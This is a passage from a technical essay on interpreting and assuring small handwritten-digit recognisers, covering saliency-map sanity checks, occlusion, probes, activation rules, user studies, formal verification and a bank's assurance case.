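Raw gradients look noisy, so researchers have proposed many variants. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually a blank one, to the input image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, which makes the map look cleaner.

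Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, used saliency maps to examine how a network misread a 4 as a 9. The network had 24 hidden ReLU units and one output, and its only task was to tell 4s from 9s. On a 4 that the network read correctly, the map was bright on the stem and the cross-bar. On a 4 that it read as a 9, the cross-bar was dim, and the upper stem and the empty space beside it were bright. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" showing that the network had ignored the cross-bar, which the paper treats as the most important difference between a 4 and a 9.

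The same map also fits a different explanation. A 9 usually has ink close to where a 4 has its cross-bar, because the loop has to close at the bottom, but an open 4 has no ink across the top. A large gradient in the empty space beside the upper stem could mean that the network is checking the right place and that this 4 is a borderline case. To decide between the two explanations, we would have to fill the gap and thin the cross-bar separately, and see which change affects the network's answer. Kumar drew the conclusion from the map of a single misread digit.

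In a network this small, the map is also less independent of the weight images than it looks. With one hidden layer, the gradient of the output's weighted sum is

gradient = sum over active units of vⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight image of hidden unit j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. Apart from an overall change in brightness, the maps for the two 4s can differ only because different members of the same 24 units were active. Listing those units, with their weight images, would explain the "shift in attention" more precisely than the map does.

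### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

A saliency map can highlight the strokes of a digit just because they are in the input, so a convincing map may not reflect what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on that learning. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains another network on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain anything the network learned.

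The MNIST networks were a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and a network with layers of 784, 2500, 1500 and 10 units, with 98.7% accuracy. For the second test, the networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, which left them no better than guessing on new digits.

The plain gradient changed substantially both when the network had random weights and when it was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation hardly changed with random weights, and after training on shuffled labels it still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten 0. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed, but the shape of the digit stayed visible.

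Multiplying a map by the input image partly explains the mixed result. The background of an MNIST image is 0, so even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a 3 look like a speckled 3 on a blank background. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows such a 3, from a network fitted to randomised data, and proposes a modified method that removes it. Convolution is a second cause. Adebayo and colleagues built a model from a single random 3 by 3 kernel, a ReLU and a sum, and its saliency maps still traced the edges in the image. The pattern of active units at an edge differs from the pattern in a uniform area, so the gradient differs too, even when the kernel is untrained.

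Later work has weakened the conclusion that methods which fail these tests are useless. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that an MNIST image contains only the digit. A trained network should highlight the digit, but a random one may well do so too, so the similarity between their maps is no basis for judging the method. They therefore added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient. It highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

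Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test. Two unrelated noise pictures have nothing in common, so a method that ignores the network and returns random pixels seems highly sensitive to its weights. They also noted that randomised upper layers still receive the activations of the trained lower layers, so a pixel that the lower layers don't respond to should stay unimportant however the upper layers change. When they covered the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the prediction, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the randomisation test's ranking.

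Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one common measure of similarity because of this criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. After its researchers randomised the last three layers of a network for photographs, the maps from their new method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a similarity of only about 0.5 on another measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems about right for tasks where a trained and a random network ought to give different maps.

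### The same tests for weight images

Weight images pass the simplest version of the test automatically. If we replace a digit template with random numbers, the image becomes white noise, and its similarity to the original is close to zero. But this only confirms that the image depends on the weights, which by Binder's argument doesn't show that it is informative.

Weight images do much worse in the layer-by-layer version of the test. If we randomise everything above the first layer of 3Blue1Brown's network, accuracy falls to about 10%, but the sixteen first-layer pictures don't change. Someone who looked only at these pictures could not tell a working recogniser from a broken one. By the standard that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps, a first-layer weight image fails at every step except the last, when the first layer itself is randomised.

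Shuffled labels pose a subtler problem. Training builds first-layer weight images out of training images whatever the labels are, so the weight images of a network that has memorised meaningless labels should also show smooth patches and perhaps even pseudo-digits. Smoothness would then be evidence that the network was trained on handwriting, but not that it learned to read it. It would take little work to train the same network once with the correct labels and once with shuffled ones, mix up the weight images, and ask people to sort them. The shuffled-weight control for AI readers is similar but easier to pass, because shuffling the weights also destroys the smoothness.

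### Covering pixels and removing units

Occlusion is the most direct way to ask about a stroke. We cover part of the image, run the network again, and record the change in the score:

effect = z(original image) − z(image with the part covered)

Covering part of an image shows how much the score would change if that part looked like the cover. The method needs one image and permission to run the network, but not the weights, so it also works on a recogniser that a company offers only as an online service. If the network has no hidden layers and the cover is black, the effect is the sum of weight times brightness over the covered pixels, which is the calculation that opened this section.

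The main weakness is the choice of cover. On MNIST, a black patch removes ink but can't add any. Black patches on the misread 4 would show how much the stem and the cross-bar matter, but they would have no effect in the gap at the top, which is already black. To test the gap, we have to draw in it. A grey or white patch would do so crudely, but it would also create an image unlike any handwritten digit, and we could mistake the network's response to the odd patch for a response to the missing stroke. Each result also applies only to the change tested, whereas formal verification aims to check a whole range of changes at once.

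Kumar also covered random 7 by 7 patches of test images, but to compare networks rather than to explain a single answer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.847 with 24 hidden units and 0.862 with 64. The larger network performed slightly better with ink missing, but these scores don't identify which ink mattered.

Occlusion is also useful for checking other explanations. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) tested image classifiers that explain each decision by assigning evidence to parts of the object, such as a bird's wing. The test replaced a part with its mean colour and recomputed the explanation. Existing classifiers still assigned the blank patch 75 to 95% of the evidence it had before. These networks mix information from the whole image at every position, so evidence that seemed to come from the wing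 had come from elsewhere. For existing classifiers, the rank correlation between the evidence assigned to a part and the actual effect of removing it was at most 0.34, compared with 0.94 for a classifier that Tomczyk and colleagues designed to compute each part's evidence from that part alone.

We can do the same inside the network by fixing a hidden unit's activation at some value, which removes the unit's influence, and seeing whether the answer returns to 4. This needs full access to the network. In Kumar's network the result is easy to interpret, because each hidden unit adds vⱼ times its activation to the output's weighted sum. The replacement value still matters, since setting units to zero gave confusing results in Casper's challenge.

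In deeper networks, removing a unit that matters can leave the answer unchanged. Suppose two units respond to the 4's long stem, each with an activation of 3, and the next layer adds the activations but caps the total at 3. Removing either unit leaves the total at 3, so only removing both shows that the stem matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and cites language models in which other pathways made up for a removed component. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the removed unit matters, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

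### Probes and control tasks

A probe tests whether a layer carries some piece of information. Suppose we suspect that the network mistook the open top of the 4 for a closed one. We collect many images, label each one as open or closed at the top, record the activations h of a hidden layer, and train a small classifier on them:

q = sigmoid(u · h + c)

If q is close to 1 for the misread 4, the activations it produces resemble those produced by digits with closed tops. The method needs access to the activations and a large set of labelled images. MNIST has no labels for open and closed tops, and knowing the digit isn't enough to assign them, because many people close their 4s.

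The best-known failure of probes is that they can detect information the network carries but doesn't use. For example, the layer's activations might show whether the top of a character is closed, even if the output weights make no use of that information. A probe's weights u are also a filter rather than a pattern, so a unit can have a large weight because it helps cancel noise in other units, even if it carries no information about the feature itself.

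High accuracy can also come from the probe or the input rather than from anything the network learned. A linear classifier that reads the pixels directly recognises about 92% of MNIST digits, so a probe that recognises 95% from a hidden layer does only about three percentage points better. The paper's title refers to a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Similarly, the paper found that a simple probe on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether each of 300 film reviews was favourable.

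One remedy is to run the same probe on a randomised network and count only the difference between the two results. According to the paper, this eliminates some false discoveries and greatly shrinks many of the remaining effects. Another is a control task, in which the probe has to learn an arbitrary labelling. If a probe detects loops by separating 0, 6, 8 and 9 from the other digits, the control might separate an arbitrary group such as 0, 2, 5 and 7. If the probe does equally well on both, the layer probably just separates the ten digits, and the result is not evidence of a loop detector. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can run a removal experiment, in which they erase the information from the activations and see whether the network's answers change.

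### Rules over activations

Feature-guided analysis turns activations into rules that people can read. An engineer labels images with a property, records the activations of some layers, and trains a decision tree to predict the property from those activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the property is present". The method keeps only the rules that correctly classify every training image they cover, then picks the one that covers the most images.

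A rule is judged by its precision, the share of images satisfying the rule that have the property, and its recall, the share of images with the property that satisfy the rule. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method, whose original code was not public, and tried it on three MNIST recognisers. The properties were the ten digits and four groups of digits.

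| Recogniser | Average precision | Average recall | Recall for 4 | Recall for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded convolutional network | 99.6% | 60.3% | 77.7% | 60.2% |
| Network with small final layers | 99.8% | 76.4% | 71.7% | 92.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 82.3% | 92.9% | 93.6% |

Low recall means that many images of a digit don't satisfy the rule for it. In the first network, the rule for 9 has 33 conditions. Only about 7 of every 1,000 images that satisfy it are not 9s, so a user can rely on it when it holds. But about 400 of every 1,000 9s don't satisfy it. A user who took a failed rule to mean "not a 9" would be wrong about all of these, and one who sent every failed case to a human would have 40% of the 9s checked by hand. The rule also doesn't explain how the network recognises those 400. Recall is low partly because only one path is kept per property, so adding more paths should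 raise it, but would make the explanation even longer.

A rule can have high precision and still add little to what the network's output already shows. In the first network, the best rules for six of the ten digits begin with a threshold on the last-layer unit with the same number as the digit. The rule for 4, for instance, first requires unit 4 to exceed 6.38. These units appear to be the network's scores before softmax. If so, the rule mostly checks whether the network gave 4 a high score, which a user could see without the rule.

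The names of the groups may also mislead. Formica and colleagues call 0, 6, 8 and 9 "circle" and 1, 4 and 7 "line", but the method receives only lists of digits. They later tried all 375 groups of two to four digits on LeNet-5, which serves roughly as a control task. The rule for "circle" had a recall of 70.7%, while the rule for 1 and 2, which have little in common, reached 95.0%. The rules therefore give no particular reason to believe that the network detects circles. The rule for 4 and 9 had the second-highest recall on the training images and covered 96.2% of the test images of these two digits. This is consistent with the network treating them similarly, but the rule for 0 and 5 did about as well.

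The method is also limited for the misread 4 because Formica and colleagues removed all misclassified images before building the tree, so the rules describe how the network behaves when it classifies correctly. We can still check which rules the 4 satisfies. If it satisfies the rule for 9, its activations match a pattern that almost only 9s produce. If it satisfies neither rule, which is quite possible with recall this low, we learn very little.

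### Whether the pictures help people predict the answer

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person looking at it. Researchers usually test usefulness with forward simulation, in which people see the explanations and then predict what the network will do.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with 200 people. The researchers used curves instead of images so that nobody could guess the answer from what the picture showed. They also used a simulated classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each curve determined its class. A heatmap either marked that part correctly or was shifted to one side.

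| Overlap between heatmap and the relevant part | Predictions that were right | People who said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | Not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Accurate heatmaps helped only some people. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many others stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule. With the worst heatmaps, people did barely better than chance, yet more than a third still believed they understood the classifier.

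Studies that only ask for opinions are hard to use. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether saliency maps gave enough information and inspired trust. Baer and colleagues found that such ratings matched people's actual performance only when the heatmaps were entirely correct, which a user of a real recogniser can't check.

Results for images are similarly modest. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps quite often had no effect, or even a harmful one. In tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting its answer, they usually helped only when the AI was wrong. Examining an error, such as a 4 read as a 9, is therefore among the better uses for a saliency map.

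Zimmermann and colleagues tested feature visualisation by showing people a photograph with a patch covered in one of two places and asking which version would excite a certain unit more. People were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations of the unit as a guide, compared with 60% with no guide. Ordinary photographs that strongly excited the unit worked about as well, at 66 to 67%. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), example photographs were a better guide than feature visualisations. For a digit recogniser, this suggests that a handful of 4s and 9s that strongly excite a unit may be as useful as a synthetic picture.

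None of these experiments tested weight images, but a similar one would be simple to run. Researchers could show people the ten templates of a linear recogniser, give them unusual digits such as a slashed 0, and ask them to predict its output. Because the templates completely determine the output, any mistakes would come from the readers rather than the pictures.

### The methods side by side

The last column of the table separates methods that measure or calculate the effect of a change from methods that only find correlations.

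| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs | Cause or association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight image | How does each pixel affect this unit's weighted sum? | None | Cause, but for the final answer only if there are no hidden layers |
| Feature visualisation | Which input excites this unit most? | None | Cause, for an artificial input |
| Saliency map (gradient) | Which pixels of this image would change the score if they changed slightly? | One image | Cause, for very small changes |
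| Occlusion | How does the score change if this part is covered? | One image and a choice of cover | Cause, for that cover |
| Removal of units | How does the answer change without this unit? | At least one image and a replacement value | Cause, though other units may hide it |
| Probe | Does this layer carry information about a property? | Many labelled images | Association |
| Rules over activations | Which activations go with a property? | Many labelled images | Association |

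## What counts as evidence that a recogniser is fit for use

A bank that wants to read handwritten amounts automatically has to decide whether a particular recogniser is good enough for that job. Weight images, probes and occlusion all provide evidence on narrower questions. Engineers can combine their results in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case, an assurance case for safety claims that engineers already use in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power. A safety case holds only for a stated context, such as a certain vehicle on certain roads.

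A score of 97% on MNIST is evidence that a network will read the amounts a bank's customers write only if there is reason to think those customers write like the people who wrote MNIST, who were American census employees and school pupils. This step in the argument is easy to leave out. A bank whose customers cross their 7s and start their 1s with a long upstroke has no reason to think they write like that group.

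### A bank's reader of handwritten amounts

Suppose the bank scans paying-in slips, cuts each amount into single digits and passes the digits to the recogniser. A clerk checks every amount that the system reads with low confidence. The bank's main claim could be that at most 1 in 10,000 of the amounts accepted without a check is wrong. Five narrower claims would support it.

| Claim | Weight image | Probe | Testing | Proof |
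|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on customers' writing | Suggests cases to test | Shows whether a layer separates, say, crossed and plain 7s | Main evidence, if the sample comes from customers | Very little, because nobody can define the right answer for every image |
| Stability under small changes | Gives a limit if there are no hidden layers | Very little | Finds failures | Main evidence, for each image checked |
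| No reliance on stray marks | Points to suspicious weights, and rules out pixels whose weights are all 0 | Shows whether a mark leaves a trace in the activations | Finds marks that change answers | Covers all marks in a chosen area, for each image checked |
| No hidden trigger | May reveal one to a viewer who knows what to look for | May flag networks that resemble known bad ones | Finds only the triggers tried | Rules out triggers of a stated form, for each image checked |
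| Safe handling of non-digits | Very little | Can learn to flag the kinds of non-digit collected | Main evidence | Covers only inputs with an exact definition, such as nearly blank boxes |

### What a test score supports

Suppose the recogniser reads 9,700 of 10,000 test digits correctly. If the digits are a random sample of the ones it will meet, the standard error of the accuracy p on n images is

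√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000) = 0.0017

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.33 percentage points, either way, so it runs from 96.67% to 97.33%. The interval is much wider for a small group of digits. If only 100 of the images are crossed 7s, an accuracy of 97% on them is uncertain by more than 3 points either way.

A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, so a perfect result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but does not show that the rate is zero.

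The bank's claim is about whole amounts, which are harder to get right than single digits. If errors are independent, a recogniser that reads 97% of digits correctly will read a five-digit amount correctly 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The clerk therefore has to catch nearly all the errors, and the bank has to test the system with the clerk's checks included. By the same calculation as before, about 30,000 accepted amounts with no mistakes, or about 47,000 with one, would support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

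These figures also assume that trials are independent, but digits written by the same person are not. Suppose the 10,000 digits come from 500 customers who wrote 20 each, and errors on two digits by the same customer have a correlation of 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the interval widens from 0.33 to 0.57 points either way.

A larger sample doesn't make up for testing the wrong kind of input. In the nine-pixel stroke detector, moving the stroke up by just one row lowers the weighted sum from 6 to −3. MNIST-C, a public test set from 2019, applies fifteen kinds of corruption to the MNIST test digits, including shear, rotation, blur, stripes and spatter. These corruptions made the standard recognisers tested much less accurate, although people could still read the digits. Several networks with defences against deliberate attacks did worse on the corrupted digits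 than undefended networks. A bank therefore can't assume that test results for one kind of disturbance apply to another.

### How a program proves that an answer is stable

Formal verification replaces a sample of disturbed images with a proof about all of them. The usual property concerns one image x with the correct digit c. For every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε at each pixel, and for every other digit k, the program has to prove that

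z_c(x′) > z_k(x′)

A recogniser without hidden layers is the only kind whose weight images and biases contain everything needed to prove that small pixel changes cannot alter its answer. Changing each pixel by up to ε can reduce the lead of class c's score over class k's by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the lead is 3 and that sum is 60, no change smaller than 0.05 per pixel can put k ahead of c.

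If the network has hidden layers, the program works out a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. To find the highest possible weighted sum, it takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative one. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0.

In the two-pixel edge detector, for example, unit A has weights of (1, −1), unit B has weights of (−1, 1), and the output adds their activations. Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.4) and each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.2, so pixel 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and pixel 2 between 0.2 and 0.6. We want to prove that the output stays below 0.7.

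| | All cases together | Pixel 1 at least as bright | Pixel 2 brighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of A | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0 |
| Activation of A | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of B | −0.6 to 0.2 | −0.6 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Activation of B | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Output | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |

The first attempt fails because it adds the highest activation of A to the highest activation of B, and the two units are never active together. Splitting the problem where A switches on removes this impossible combination. The output is then at most 0.6 in one case and 0.2 in the other, so the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. With thirty units that might be on or off, there could be up to about a billion cases, so the best programs use tighter bounds than these intervals and split only where necessary.

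### What verification programs can currently prove

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen verification programs did on the same problems. One set of 72 problems used an MNIST recogniser joined to a second network that produces slanted (sheared) versions of a digit. The task in each was to determine whether the recogniser would read every version within a certain range of slants correctly. Six programs solved all 72, proving that it would in 64 and would not in 8. A range of slants is closer to how handwriting varies than a separate brightness change at each pixel, but the proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce.

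Another set of 180 problems used nine networks, each with seven layers of 250 units. The networks were trained on MNIST, photographed house numbers or small colour photographs, and the published counts combine all three datasets. The two best programs proved 25 properties, refuted 127 and left 28 undecided, with an average time limit of 30 seconds. To refute a property, a program has to supply an input that violates it, so the bank would get an image to examine.

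Size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a digit recogniser. The competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how its weights are arranged, as well as on what it does. In one set of problems, the organisers included networks that a program had rewritten to be harder to verify without changing their behaviour. The two best programs solved all 120 problems in that set, while the fourth-placed program solved 90%.

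A result of "proved" is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen programs in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed program 94 times. When programs disagreed, the organisers accepted a refutation only if its counterexample worked, but they had no comparable check for proofs. They eventually want programs to output proofs that others can check. Many methods also analyse the network as if it used exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so an answer very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

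A correct proof may still cover the wrong kind of change. A limit of 0.05 per pixel covers a slightly brighter scan, but a skipping pen can exceed it by changing a few pixels from 1 to 0. Paterson and colleagues warn that such limits are mathematically convenient but can lose the real-world meaning that safety depends on.

The proofs also apply to individual images, so the bank still needs a sample to draw conclusions about new customers. Ladner and his co-authors list a photograph classifier that was right on 83.5% of its test images. On 66.0% of the test images, it was right and a program could prove that its answer was stable. Both percentages are estimates from a sample, with intervals like those calculated above.

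### Stray marks, hidden triggers and non-digits

First-layer weights alone can settle part of the claim about stray marks. If every first-layer weight on a pixel is exactly 0, ink there cannot affect the answer, whatever the later layers do. An engineer could therefore set all the weights on the outermost pixels to 0. If blank pixels have the value 0, this leaves the answer unchanged for every digit that doesn't reach the edge. The engineer has to check the numbers, because a weight of 0.001 looks the same as 0 in the picture.

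The rest of the system can undo this protection. MNIST digits are centred by their centre of mass, and a bank that uses an MNIST recogniser has to centre its digits the same way. Suppose a digit has 100 units of ink, and a mark with 5 units lies 12 pixels from its centre. The mark moves the centre of mass by 5 × 12 / 105 = 0.57 pixels, so the recogniser receives the digit about half a pixel out of place, even if it ignores the mark itself. A proof about the network alone doesn't cover this effect, but a test on scanned slips would.

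Hidden triggers are harder to rule out because the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the size of the trigger. A black and white patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 512 patterns and 676 positions, which makes 346,112 tests for one digit. Running these tests on a hundred digits is feasible for a small recogniser. A 5 by 5 patch would need about 19 billion tests per digit. Verification can cover every pattern at a given position at once, but only for the digits and positions checked. Cryptographic results also show that no practical inspection can find every backdoor in every kind of network. For a recogniser this small, the bank's best evidence is probably where the network came from. The bank can train a new one in minutes from images and software it has checked itself.

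Non-digits cause trouble because softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the ten digits. For a recogniser without hidden layers, the scores for a blank box are just the biases, which weight images don't show. If the bias for 1 is 4 higher than the other nine, the recogniser reads a blank box as a 1 with a probability of 0.86. The bank should collect blanks, commas, currency signs and crossed-out digits, and measure how many the system accepts. The bank could also train a probe to flag non-digits, although the probe may miss kinds that were not in its training data.

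### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A proof that treats the network as a black box may not explain why the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using proofs to measure how well someone understands a network. They reasoned that a person who knows how it works can skip unnecessary checks, so a good explanation should allow a short proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

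Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copies the number with the most attention. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can also check every one.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
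|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's three main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter but guarantees much less. Each short proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. These parts look like noise, and nobody knows how they combine, so the proof has to add up worst cases that may never occur together. Among the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, explanations that matched the network more faithfully tended to give tighter guarantees.

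Other researchers have used the method to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as reorderings of four or five objects. Its new explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did, which is a more objective reason to prefer it than how convincing it sounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes the same general point that the method favours accuracy and simplicity in an explanation.

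Until recently, researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one, in principle, from a crosscoder, a second network that describes activations in many layers with one shared list of features. For the full language models in the study, the errors are still so large that the guarantee is useless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a more limited approach and uses verification programs to prove that a small part of an image classifier, called a circuit, agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs. Its circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods.

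A compact proof would be of limited help to the bank. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the right answer is defined for every input, so a proof can cover them all. Nobody has a formula that gives the right digit for every possible image, or the probability that a customer will write that image. The bank could ask for a proof of accuracy on its 10,000 test images, but running the network on them gives the exact figure in seconds. A short proof would show that someone's explanation of how the recogniser works is nearly complete, which is a stronger test of the explanation than judging whether its pictures look convincing.

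### What published guidance requires

The most detailed guidance for building such a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and his co-authors work through the example of a stop-sign detector, which must find a sign in 95% of the video frames where one is within 80 metres. Engineers translate this into a score that the network must reach in rain, fog and glare. For the bank, the equivalent step would turn "1 wrong amount in 10,000" into limits for digits, slants, pens and scanners.

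AMLAS requires verification data that the developers have never seen, and recommends including more than the usual share of difficult cases. It treats formal proof as a useful addition where the network and the property allow it. Experts can also review whether the requirements are the right ones and, where interpretability is itself a requirement, judge whether explanations make sense. For example, hospital staff might look at a system's map of an eye scan without seeing its diagnosis. None of this means that the appearance of the weights is evidence that a network is accurate.

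The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 divides the methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical methods, with field trials among the empirical ones. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods. Observing the system at work in a field trial is different from inspecting its weights.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including measures against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article mentions visual inspection of weights. A picture might help to explain a system under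 Article 13, but it could hardly replace the accuracy figures. A system that reads paying-in slips is probably not high-risk under the Act, which reserves that category for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment.

### Whether sensible-looking features justify trust

People who see strokes in a weight image may still feel that they have a reason to trust the recogniser. Written out, the argument has four premises:

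1. The weight images look like strokes and loops.
2. If they do, the network's units detect strokes and loops.
3. The network uses these detectors to recognise digits.
4. A network that recognises digits in this way will read customers' writing correctly.

The first premise depends on who chose the pictures and the colour scale. It is more credible if viewers see every unit on the same colour scale, mixed with pictures from untrained networks. The second also depends on the biases, and testing the third requires an experiment that removes units or covers strokes. Researchers can check all three premises, which may well be true for some networks.

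The fourth premise has clear counterexamples. The recognisers that GPT-6 Astra built from stroke and loop detectors classify only about half of the MNIST digits correctly, while 3Blue1Brown's network, whose weight images look almost random, classifies 96% correctly. Sensible features are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy.

A pattern inside a network can also fit the development data perfectly and fail on new images. Formica and colleagues reprint results from an earlier study of rules based on activations, in which one network tracked the centre line of a runway. One rule was supposed to identify runways without skid marks. It was right about every training image it covered, but its precision on the test images was 0%.

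In a more modest version of the argument, sensible pictures are weak evidence that a recogniser is sound, and the evidence is weaker the more often faulty recognisers have them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank is 90% confident that a recogniser is sound, and that 80% of sound recognisers and 60% of faulty ones have sensible-looking pictures. Seeing such pictures should raise the bank's confidence only to 92%. If 5% of sound recognisers and 50% of faulty ones have large weights near the border, seeing those weights should lower its confidence from 90% to 47%.

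This difference supports the best defence of weight images, which is that they can reveal faults that tests missed. Pearce and colleagues found such a fault when their pictures showed large values near the border. When a picture suggests a fault, a few runs of the network can confirm it. The bank can then correct the weights or retrain the network, and add the marked digits to its tests. In the assurance case, the new test result is the evidence, and the picture explains why someone ran the test.

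An inspection that finds nothing is harder to interpret, but the bank can measure how strong this evidence is. It could plant known faults in copies of the recogniser, mix these with sound copies, and ask inspectors to find the faulty ones. Suppose they find 18 of 20 and raise no false alarms. If the bank had put the chance of such a fault at 10%, a clean inspection would lower it to about 1%. But with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be as low as 68%, in which case a clean inspection would lower the chance only to about 3%. Both figures apply only to the kinds of fault the bank planted.
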